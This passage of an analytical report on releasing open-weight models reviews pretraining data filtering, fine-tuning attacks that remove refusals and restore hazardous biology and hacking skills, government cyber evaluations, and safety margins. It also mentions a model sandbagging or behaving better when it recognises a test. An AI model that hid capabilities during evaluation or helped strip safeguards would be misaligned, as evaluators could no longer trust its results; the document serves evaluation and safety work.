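The lost text also comes mostly from neighbouring subjects. If 300,000 of the 400,000 documents lost at a cut-off of 0.1 come from the corpus's 500,000 harmless biology documents, the model loses 60% of its ordinary biology, although the whole corpus shrinks by only 4%.

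A second check can improve the trade-off. Suppose the developer removes every document scoring above 0.5 and sends those scoring between 0.01 and 0.5 to a better classifier, which is right 90% of the time. The developer then misses 480 hazardous documents and loses 192,000 harmless ones, both fewer than with a single cut-off of 0.1.

O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. They set their classifier's cut-off at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in the last phase of pretraining. A cut-off of 0.5 would have removed about 2%.

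### Training a filtered model and its twin

To find out what a filter does, a developer needs to compare the filtered model with an unfiltered one that has the same architecture and amount of training. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from the web, and the last 50 billion contained more science and instructions. They trained the filtered models on slightly more than one pass over the remaining text to keep the number of tokens the same for every model.

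| Filter | Documents removed, main phase | Documents removed, last phase | Hazard-related knowledge, multiple choice | Hazard-related knowledge, separate answers | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list throughout | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then both stages in the last phase | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

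Two tests measured hazard-related knowledge, and guessing would score about 25% on either. The first used WMDP-Bio questions. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In the second test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

The filtered models scored close to chance on the second test. On multiple-choice questions, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of that lead could come from test-taking skill, but it could also come from real knowledge that got past the filter, so the result does not show that the filter kept all such knowledge out.

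The filtered models lost little general knowledge. The MMLU score fell from 44.9% to 43.2% with the word list throughout, and to 44.8% with the less strict filter. But the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of their separate test of harmless biology because those subjects overlapped too much with WMDP-Bio, so they did not measure the loss where it was probably largest. A developer whose customers include hospitals or vaccine researchers should test those subjects separately and decide how much loss it can accept.

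Training a full-size twin is affordable at this size. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered all of O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining runs. Most developers would not train a model with trillions of parameters twice, so they would have to compare smaller twins and assume the effect holds at full size.

A developer that discovers a hazard late may prefer to continue training on filtered data. That prevents the model from learning more of the material but doesn't remove what it already knows. To get the protection that O'Brien and colleagues tested, the developer would have to retrain the model from scratch on filtered data.

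### What an attacker can put back

The researchers then tried to teach their models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning each one on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. This is useful for an open-weight model because most people who fine-tune it will have no interest in weapons.

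The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so computing power would not stop a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good data may be the bigger obstacle. Making the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. That argument is reasonable for a lone novice but weaker for a well-funded group, and once any group has trained and shared such a model, others can use it without repeating the work.

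Filtering did not stop models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of hazardous papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Anyone who connects a filtered model to a search tool could get the same result. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

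O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could read the papers without a model, which limits how much help the model adds. This point is less reassuring for a strong model, because it could combine dozens of papers and explain them to someone who couldn't follow them alone.

They also added false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to confuse the models further. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and in several tests it made the models better at answering the questions.

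### Filtering tokens and other later work

Filtering whole documents can miss small amounts of unwanted material in the documents that are kept. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, some of which contained a few words of French, and it still picked up basic French. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore tried to remove only the hazardous tokens and keep the rest of each document. They could not train models large enough to test dangerous skills, so as a substitute they removed medical knowledge and tried to preserve biology.

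The trained models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained on token-filtered data predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Document filtering was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with only about one-thirtieth of the compute. The token-filtered model did about as well as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

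The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model was far smaller than current releases. Medicine is also a broad field, and a developer might find it harder to mark the hazardous tokens in a narrow part of virology.

Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, which counters the common criticism that a model may need to know about a hazard to refuse questions about it. Filtering also worked with a poor classifier if they lowered the cut-off and used enough training compute, which addresses another common criticism, that no classifier catches everything.

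Filtering is less useful against bad behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as being insulting or too willing to help. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text. The model was only slightly harder to fine-tune for harmful answers than an unfiltered one, and it was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

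The evidence still has important gaps. Casper and colleagues ask whether a model can develop a dangerous ability from harmless text, and whether filtering out data from one field weakens its abilities in another. In July 2026, Thinking Machines still described the removal of dangerous specialist knowledge as an active research question.

Commercial developers have disclosed little that could settle these questions. OpenAI reports in the gpt-oss model card that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, reusing filters from GPT-4o. In August 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned such filtering, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. OpenAI found that gpt-oss stayed below its High threshold, but without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered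 data, nobody can tell how much the filtering contributed.

### Why cybersecurity is harder to filter

Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of facts about particular organisms and laboratory methods. These facts appear in a small share of documents, and a model can't work them out from unrelated text. It also can't easily check its guesses, because that requires laboratory experiments.

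Hacking depends more on general skill. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read code, understand how the program uses memory, and try something else when the first attempt fails, all of which it learns from ordinary programming. Useful security facts are also spread through ordinary software data, since a note explaining a bug fix often describes the flaw. A model can also test its own work by running it, so reinforcement learning can improve the skill without any text about hacking.

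Kimi K3 seemed at first to be a counterexample because it was much better at coding than at developing exploits. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals do not explain its poor results. If K3 learned largely from Claude's filtered answers, as The Decoder suggests, then leaving out offensive material can limit how well a strong coding model develops exploits. The next version of the model showed that the gap between the two skills could close quickly.

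### Kimi K3.1 Pro

As Moonshot post-trained K3.1 Pro, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security-related text in the mid-training data, which is used between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

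Moonshot then compared the resulting model with a similar version whose training data still included this material. Its internal test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other models.

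| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered version | 90.5% |

These are all Moonshot's own figures, and nobody had independently verified them when the company announced the model. The test appears to be small, since all four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19). If the test had 21 tasks, the filtered version solved only two fewer than the unfiltered one, which could easily be chance.

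Even at face value, filtering had a modest effect. The unfiltered version scored 57 points higher than K3, and filtering removed about a sixth of that gain, so the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker using the released model would need four or five attempts to match what the unfiltered version achieved in three.

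The comparison is not a fair test of filtering from the start, because K3.1 Pro builds on the same base as K3 and so kept whatever K3 had learned about security. Moonshot may also have missed some material. But the scores fit the view that a developer cannot remove much hacking ability while continuing to improve a model's general coding.

Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, filtering also moved the model from slightly ahead of DeepSeek's open-weight model to slightly behind it. That change would matter under a threshold that forbids extending the open-weight frontier, but a difference of one task in 21 is too small to justify a release decision.

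### Tencent Hy4

Tencent released Hy4 in November 2026 with a similar restriction. It kept training material on finding software flaws and helping to fix them, but excluded material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses, according to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. A shorter version in The Straits Times, under the same title, adds reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) to this list of exclusions.

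This division between defence and attack is difficult to maintain. A model that finds a flaw does part of an attacker's work, and the code that repairs the flaw shows attackers where to look. Removing attack techniques from the training data also makes a model less useful to defenders. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems before criminals do, and analysts use reverse engineering to understand malicious software.

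Tencent's security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. Sunil and Baptista mention no comparison with an unfiltered version, so the finding doesn't show whether filtering the training data made a difference. Hy4 might have been too weak at hacking to pose a higher risk even without the filter.

Tencent says Hy4 has substantial knowledge of biology but is less able than some of the most advanced models to design open-ended experiments, according to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*. The company concluded that the model would not make harmful experiments meaningfully easier. Further training or better tools may overcome this kind of limit in designing experiments.

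## Testing a model in the form a downloader could make of it

People who download a model can change it before they use it. Many developers still support a release by reporting the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the finished model declines. That rate applies only to users who leave the model unchanged and openly ask it for help.

### Why refusal rates are weak evidence

Even an unchanged model's refusal rate depends heavily on the requests. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June 2026, scored 98.5% on StrongREJECT, a common refusal test, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). In the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the model refused most of 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. But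 it never refused when CAISI set it ten long tasks in developing software exploits. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI set it, and that it was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability.

The wording of the requests probably explains this. A penetration tester and a criminal need the same exploit, so a request that doesn't state its purpose looks like ordinary security work.

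The choice of test can also make a model look much safer. All nine models in the Inkling card scored between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT. On the adversarial part of another test, FORTRESS, their scores ranged from 36.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 96.0% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 scored only 55.1% on the harmless requests in FORTRESS, presumably because it refused many of them.

Refusals also hide a model's ability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it declined to answer. After OpenAI trained it not to refuse and gave it further biology training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

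### Four versions of the same model

A developer can find out what a downloader could do with the weights by testing four versions of the model, each with less protection or more harmful training than the one before.

| Version tested | Who could use it | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| As shipped, with the service's filters | Customers of the hosted service | How well the whole service blocks misuse |
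| Weights alone, without the filters | Anyone running a private copy | How much the model's own refusals block |
| Refusals trained away | Anyone who makes or finds a modified copy | What the model can already do |
| Harmful capability trained up | A group with money, data and training skill | What others could turn the model into |

The tests get more expensive further down the table, so it makes sense to start at the top. If the weights alone cross the release threshold, the developer can stop testing. A good result in the first two rows clears the model only for hosted use.

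Comparing the versions also shows why a score is low. If the score rises sharply once the refusals are removed, the model already had the ability. If the score stays the same, the model probably lacks the ability, and the developer can ask whether more training would supply it.

When a model's weights will be public, one skilled person can fine-tune it and share the result with everyone else. That most people who would misuse the model don't know how to train one is therefore a poor reason to skip fine-tuning when testing it.

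Testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow, and give every model the same number. An attacker who can check whether an attempt worked, for example by running an exploit, needs only one success.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which used a nearly finished copy of the model and covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI left out self-improvement, the third field in its framework, because the model was not close to the High level there and extra fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

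The imagined attacker has technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of several million dollars at most, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own best reinforcement-learning methods.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% while preserving its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and to answer specialist questions, including some about errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a prepared program or system to find a hidden string. They gave it a terminal, security software and a web browser, and blocked sites that contained the solutions.

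The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High in both fields. For biology, the comparison used a version of o3 without refusals and also included the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
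| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | Similar | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
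| Five simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Even with extra training on protocol errors, the model stayed below the expert baseline of 54% on ProtocolQA. The fairest comparison with other open-weight models uses the original gpt-oss without its browser. In that comparison, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests.

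Cybersecurity training raised the score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error. Other methods, such as imitating successful solutions or choosing the best of several next steps, added at most four percentage points. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser helped it make progress only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches.

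Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimate that 367 attempts per challenge would bring the success rate on professional challenges to 75%. Someone searching open-source code on a private machine could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live company network would probably attract attention.

The researchers also checked whether halving several biology datasets before pretraining had affected gpt-oss. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount, performed about as well as gpt-oss on both general and biology tests, so the reduction seems to have had little effect. The two models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on the full datasets.

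OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss did not substantially advance the open-weight frontier in biology is fairly well supported. The team fine-tuned only its own model and left the rival models unmodified, which made gpt-oss look more advanced relative to them. If its lead was small under those conditions, its lead over rivals that had also been fine-tuned would probably be smaller.

The finding that the model stayed below High depends more on trust. It uses o3 as the measure of what is safe, but o3 had already passed expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time. A model slightly below o3 could therefore be only slightly below the threshold. The tests were also mostly harmless substitutes for real tasks, and the training data was small and incomplete, with no previously unknown flaws in real software, for example. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more pretraining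 on the filtered documents or better agent software could have given further gains.

### What METR could check

OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review the experiment before the release. METR, which published its account in October 2025, saw an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from the fine-tuned model. The results and transcripts were for o4-mini because OpenAI had not yet run the experiment on gpt-oss, so METR could review the method but not confirm the later results.

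OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to the confidential draft, and it says its conclusions did not change.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It concentrated on ProtocolQA, the one biology test on which o3 had not passed the expert baseline, because the result there seemed especially likely to decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI made several changes:

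- It corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and tested all the models again.
- It added the protocols with planted errors, so that the fine-tuning covered the skill ProtocolQA measures.
- It published more about the assumed attacker, the effect of extra computing time and the results with refusals removed.

METR counts five of the six urgent recommendations as implemented and one as partly addressed. Its table lists eight of all 17 recommendations as implemented, while OpenAI counts nine. OpenAI adopted only two of the six suggestions for additional tests.

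The partly addressed item was a request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology but did not share them with METR or explain how it had chosen them. This is a serious gap because outsiders can examine how well OpenAI measured the model, but without the thresholds they cannot tell how much more capable it would have had to be for OpenAI to withhold it.

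METR also describes a case that OpenAI's assumptions don't cover. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work, then publish the improved weights. An attacker could then start from a much better model than the original without paying for the training.

### The assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines combined several kinds of testing for Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model it released in July 2026, and for the smaller Inkling-Small. It divided its internal tests into three groups. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured the models' knowledge and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a wide range of harmful requests, some of them made to a model with software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images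 and audio. The harmless prompts show whether a model can distinguish the two or refuses anything with alarming words.

The company reports that both models performed similarly to other open-weight models in all three groups. The four outside organisations that had early access to Inkling covered areas where a developer's own staff may miss problems, such as long conversations with vulnerable users and attempts at sabotage.

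Thinking Machines Lab also ran a fine-tuning study, using versions of the models with refusals suppressed to estimate how much harm they could do without safeguards. It concluded that Inkling gave no material help beyond what other open-weight models already offered. Inkling still sometimes complied with harmful requests framed as role-play or asked indirectly, and the company recommends that businesses add their own filters.

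The conclusion is plausible, since Inkling trailed GLM-5.2 on most of the coding tests in the card. But the card gives detailed scores for coding, mathematics and refusals, and only conclusions for dangerous capabilities. Someone deciding whether to rely on the assessment would want to know how much fine-tuning the company did and how much the scores changed.

Thinking Machines usefully asked whether a model makes an existing capability easier to use, which a capability score doesn't measure. Inkling accepts images and audio, and Thinking Machines offers a service for customizing it. A model with no new dangerous knowledge can still be more helpful to a novice who can show it a photograph of a failed experiment.

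### Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI test important models themselves, including Chinese ones whose developers publish few safety results. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers, as a private user would. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

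AISI got a similar result on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. On long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched a closed model almost seven months older, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also describes the model as strongest on short, well-defined tasks. A developer would overestimate what the model can do alone if it tested only short tasks, and might miss how much the model could help a skilled person if it tested only full attacks.

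UK AISI / CAISI (2026) then tested Kimi K3 together and published the results four days before the planned release of its weights. They used two tests:

- ExploitBench gives the model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs website code, along with the patch that fixes each one. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can.
- "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

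| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to gain full control | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The exact ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder. They count milestones on the way to an exploit, such as making the program crash or reading memory that should be out of reach. K3 often reached some of these milestones but never gained full control, so its 32.2% is not the share of targets it broke into.

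K3 completed the network attack once in ten runs. The institutes took this as evidence that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems without human guidance, provided someone gives it initial access and tells it to attack. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path to the goal deliberately built in, so a real company with competent security staff would be harder to attack.

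The institutes tested the American models with their services' filters switched off. K3's refusals did not block the work either, which makes the comparison of ability fairer. The institutes ran only a selection of tests on K3 because of how it was hosted, and called the results preliminary. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI calls its misuse results a lower bound because it left the model's own refusals in place. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models, since it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

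GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and three points higher in the joint test about two weeks later. A developer should not rely on a lead of that size over someone else's published result.

### How much ten runs can show

One success in ten runs suggests a success rate of 10%, but ten runs are too few to measure it. The usual measure of this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range whose method of calculation captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. The intervals below assume that the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. The two best closed models in the institutes' earlier tests completed the same attack in six and seven out of ten runs.

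| Successful runs | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| 1 of 10 (Kimi K3) | 10% | 0.3–45% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 35–93% |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 5–18% |

K3's true rate could be well below 1% or above 40%. If it was exactly 10%, ten runs would produce no successes about 35% of the time. A developer whose threshold was "cannot complete the simulated attack" would then have released the model because of bad luck in the test.

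The average step reached is a better measure here because every run contributes to it, including failures. K3's average of 17, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, is good evidence that K3 was behind. It is weaker evidence of how often K3 would succeed completely, which is what matters to an attacker with many attempts.

More runs would narrow the range. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds in fewer than 5% of runs, testers need 59 runs with no successes. AISI estimated that one run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 59 would cost about $2,700. That is small compared with the cost of training a large model, so a developer has little excuse for stopping at ten runs when the release decision depends on the result.

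An attacker can use the same arithmetic. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Those attempts would cost about $1,000 at GLM-5.2's price, though on a real network failed attempts might alert the defenders.

### What can change after the test

The largest unknown is how much better other people will get at using the weights. The gpt-oss study suggests that extra training adds little, but Moonshot's later work with K3 suggests the opposite. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro, which had much more post-training on the same base, solved nearly three times as many of the company's hacking tasks as K3. That increase came within about three months, and the institutes' tests of K3 in July could not have shown it.

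The kind of training may explain the difference between the two cases. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a small set of hacking exercises, and the model failed mostly because it was generally weak at long tasks. Moonshot improved its model's general work as an agent as well as its security skills. If that is the reason, narrow malicious fine-tuning can underestimate how capable a model could become, because ordinary companies may fix the general weaknesses for legitimate reasons and publish the result.

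According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai also improved its next model, GLM-5.3, by training it specifically to find vulnerabilities in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws.

New tools can have a similar effect without any training. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) describes a system in which several copies of a model divide up the work of finding, exploiting and checking a flaw. The system solved 84.8% of 1,507 CyberGym tasks with GLM-5.2 and 84.0% with the older GLM-5.1, so changing the model made almost no difference. The figures for GLM-5.3 and for Tencent's system show that a published model in a good system can score as high as a newer one that its developer trained for the purpose. The set-ups differed, so the figures cannot be used to rank the two.

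Training methods invented after a model is tested can also improve it, and the test cannot include them. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, became common only after developers had released many of today's open-weight models. In 2025 DeepSeek trained existing Llama and Qwen models on the reasoning of its own R1, and other people then removed the refusals from some of them. Wallace and colleagues cite two such versions. Models that already had a lot of reasoning training, such as gpt-oss, may gain less from more of it, but another new method could still improve them.

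An attacker may also have more computing power than the developer assumed. A government could spend far more than the few million dollars in OpenAI's scenario, and the same budget buys more training each year. But a very well-funded group could train its own model, so the released weights matter most to groups that could afford extensive further training but not a new model.

A model that recognises it is being tested might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or fail on purpose at a dangerous task. Apollo Research looked for this kind of awareness in Inkling. Malicious fine-tuning makes deliberate failure less likely because it rewards the model for succeeding. It does not help with tests of what an unmodified model tends to do. For those, testers can make the situation as realistic as possible and compare the model's behaviour with and without obvious signs of a test.

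### Setting a safety margin

A developer can allow for later improvement by requiring the test result to be well below the threshold, as DeepSeek's policy does for its most capable models. Deciding how far below is difficult. A fixed margin in percentage points works badly because a rise from 5% to 15% reflects a much larger change in ability than a rise from 50% to 60%.

Odds, meaning successes divided by failures, are better to work with. A score of 20% has odds of 0.25, or one success for every four failures, and a score of 50% has odds of 1. CAISI's capability scale also uses odds, with 400 points representing a tenfold increase.

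Suppose a developer will not publish a model that can solve 50% of the tasks in a private hacking test. After malicious fine-tuning, the model solves 20%. The developer then makes an allowance for each thing the test could have missed, with invented figures here:

| Reason for the allowance | Odds multiplied by | Possible score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the test | – | 20% |
| Chance and errors in the test | 1.5 | 27% |
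| Better tools within a year | 2 | 43% |
| Further training within a year | 3 | 69% |

Together, the allowances multiply the odds by nine, so the model, which scored 20%, could cross the 50% limit within a year. To stay at or below the limit, it would have to score no more than 10% now.

Developers can set the multipliers by taking a model they tested a year ago, giving it today's tools and training, and measuring how far its score moves. From K3 to the unfiltered K3.1 Pro, the score on Moonshot's test rose from 33.3% to 90.5%, which raised the odds from 0.5 to 9.5, a factor of 19. If the multiplier for further training alone were 19, a model could score at most 5% under the same 50% limit. Moonshot's test was small and few attackers could match Moonshot's training, so 19 is probably too high for most cases. But the multiplier of 3 in the example could easily be too low for a base model that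 has had little post-training.

Stronger testing reduces the margin a developer needs. If the developer has already given the model good tools and extensive training, others have less to add. A developer that does only a quick fine-tuning run should leave a larger margin, which gives it a reason to test more thoroughly.

The margin also has to cover a stated period, because nobody can predict what people will do with the weights in ten years. The period can be based on how long the release will make a difference. AISI found that recent open-weight models reached the hacking ability of closed ones after four to seven months. If a closed model already has the ability in question and that lag continues, a one-year margin would cover most of the time before comparable weights are available anyway. A model that leads all others needs a longer margin.

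Every model in OpenAI's study scored 0% on the simulated networks without hints. These scores don't show how close gpt-oss was to succeeding, so they are a poor basis for any safety margin. Testers can learn more by counting completed steps, giving hints or adding easier versions of the task.

Biology has no single score to multiply, and real weapons work involves many steps that a written test cannot cover. A developer can instead require the fine-tuned model to fall clearly short of experts on several skills that a weapon-maker would need. The developer should be cautious if the case for release depends on one test, as o3's position below the High level appeared to depend on ProtocolQA. OpenAI corrected that test after METR's review, which shows how easily the measured distance from a threshold can change.

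## Deciding to delay, withhold or alter a model

After seeing the test results, a developer decides what to do with each model in the family. It can make different decisions for different model sizes, and it can revise any decision except publication.

| Option | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | The model is below the threshold by the required margin | Nobody can recall the copies |
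| Delay | The tests are incomplete or the result is too close to call | Users wait, and rivals may publish first |
| Publish a smaller or altered model | Only the largest size, or one skill, causes concern | The published version needs its own tests |
| Offer the model by API only | Filters, monitoring and bans can control the danger | Users can't run it privately, and researchers can't examine the weights |
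| Drop the model | No change makes it safe enough, or it isn't good enough to be worth releasing | The developer loses most of what it spent on training |

A delay helps only if somebody uses the time. The developer can run more tests, or defenders can repair the software that the model can attack. If the developer hasn't decided what it is waiting for, it may end the delay with the same evidence it had at the start.

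Altering a model can mean removing knowledge, as Moonshot tried to do with K3.1 Pro, or adding refusal training, which costs much less. Touvron and colleagues trained six versions of a Llama 2 chat model with different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples. As the safety data increased, Meta's own automatic raters scored answers to risky prompts much higher, and average helpfulness scores stayed the same. The models also refused harmless prompts more often, especially in a set of 210 that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe called "Christmas Crack".

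Safety training can also weaken a model's main skill. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023), a paper on Meta's programming models, reports that longer fine-tuning on safety-focused data tended to lower coding performance. Training a model to refuse more requests protects people who use the chat model as published, but those refusals can't bring a model under a capability threshold.

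API-only access is the hardest choice to interpret from outside. It lets the company both control misuse and charge for every request, so either aim could explain the decision.

### Llama 2 34B

In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 in three sizes, 7B, 13B and 70B, each as a base model and a chat model. It also reported results for a 34B model in the Llama 2 paper, but wrote in a footnote that it was delaying that model's release "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team". Meta does not appear to have ever released the 34B base or chat model.

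More than 350 people, including employees, contractors and staff of outside companies, red-teamed the models, and Meta repeated the exercises over several months as new versions appeared. Meta counted how many prompts each tester found per hour that produced a violating answer. For the 7B model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Touvron and colleagues give no such rate for the 34B model and don't say how many rounds included it, so readers cannot tell how much testing it had or how much more would have been enough.

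The 34B model went through Meta's main safety test, which used 1,974 adversarial prompts, of which 1,351 were single questions and 623 were longer conversations. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and Meta counted an answer as a violation if most of them gave it a 1 or 2.

The paper shows the violation rates only in a bar chart, where 34B has the highest rate of the four Llama sizes. That rate looks similar to Falcon's, another open-weight model, but 34B's average rating was much better, at 4.45 out of 5 against 3.88. Falcon's answers were usually short, which made them less likely to be harmful but also less helpful.

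A test with 1,974 prompts can reveal fairly small differences between models. For example, a model with a violation rate of 5% would have a 95% interval of about 4% to 6%. Assuming different models' answers are independent, chance would not easily explain the gap between that model and a sibling with a rate below roughly 3.7%.

The raters are a greater source of uncertainty. Meta warns that the results depend on its prompts, guidelines and individual raters, and that its content standards probably favoured its own models. All the testing was in English. Some violations were mild, such as giving advice without saying that the model was not a professional.

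The raters agreed closely about the Llama 2 chat models, with an average score of 0.92 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. But they agreed less about models that gave more harmful answers. The high average may therefore come mostly from plainly harmless answers, and it is weaker evidence of agreement on the few doubtful answers that determine the violation rate.

Results from two automatic tests are available for every model size. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and the table gives the percentage of answers that were both truthful and informative. ToxiGen measures the percentage of answers that are toxic toward minority groups.

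| Size | Base model, truthful | Base model, toxic | Chat model, truthful | Chat model, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 33.3% | 21.3% | 57.0% | 0.00% |
| 13B | 41.9% | 26.1% | 62.2% | 0.00% |
| 34B | 43.5% | 21.2% | 67.2% | 0.02% |
| 70B | 50.2% | 24.6% | 64.1% | 0.01% |

On these tests, 34B looks no worse than the other three sizes. Its base model was the least toxic of the four, and its chat model was the most truthful, although its three-point lead over 70B amounts to only about 25 questions. Neither test covers requests for help with a crime, so a model can do well on both and still respond badly to Meta's adversarial prompts.

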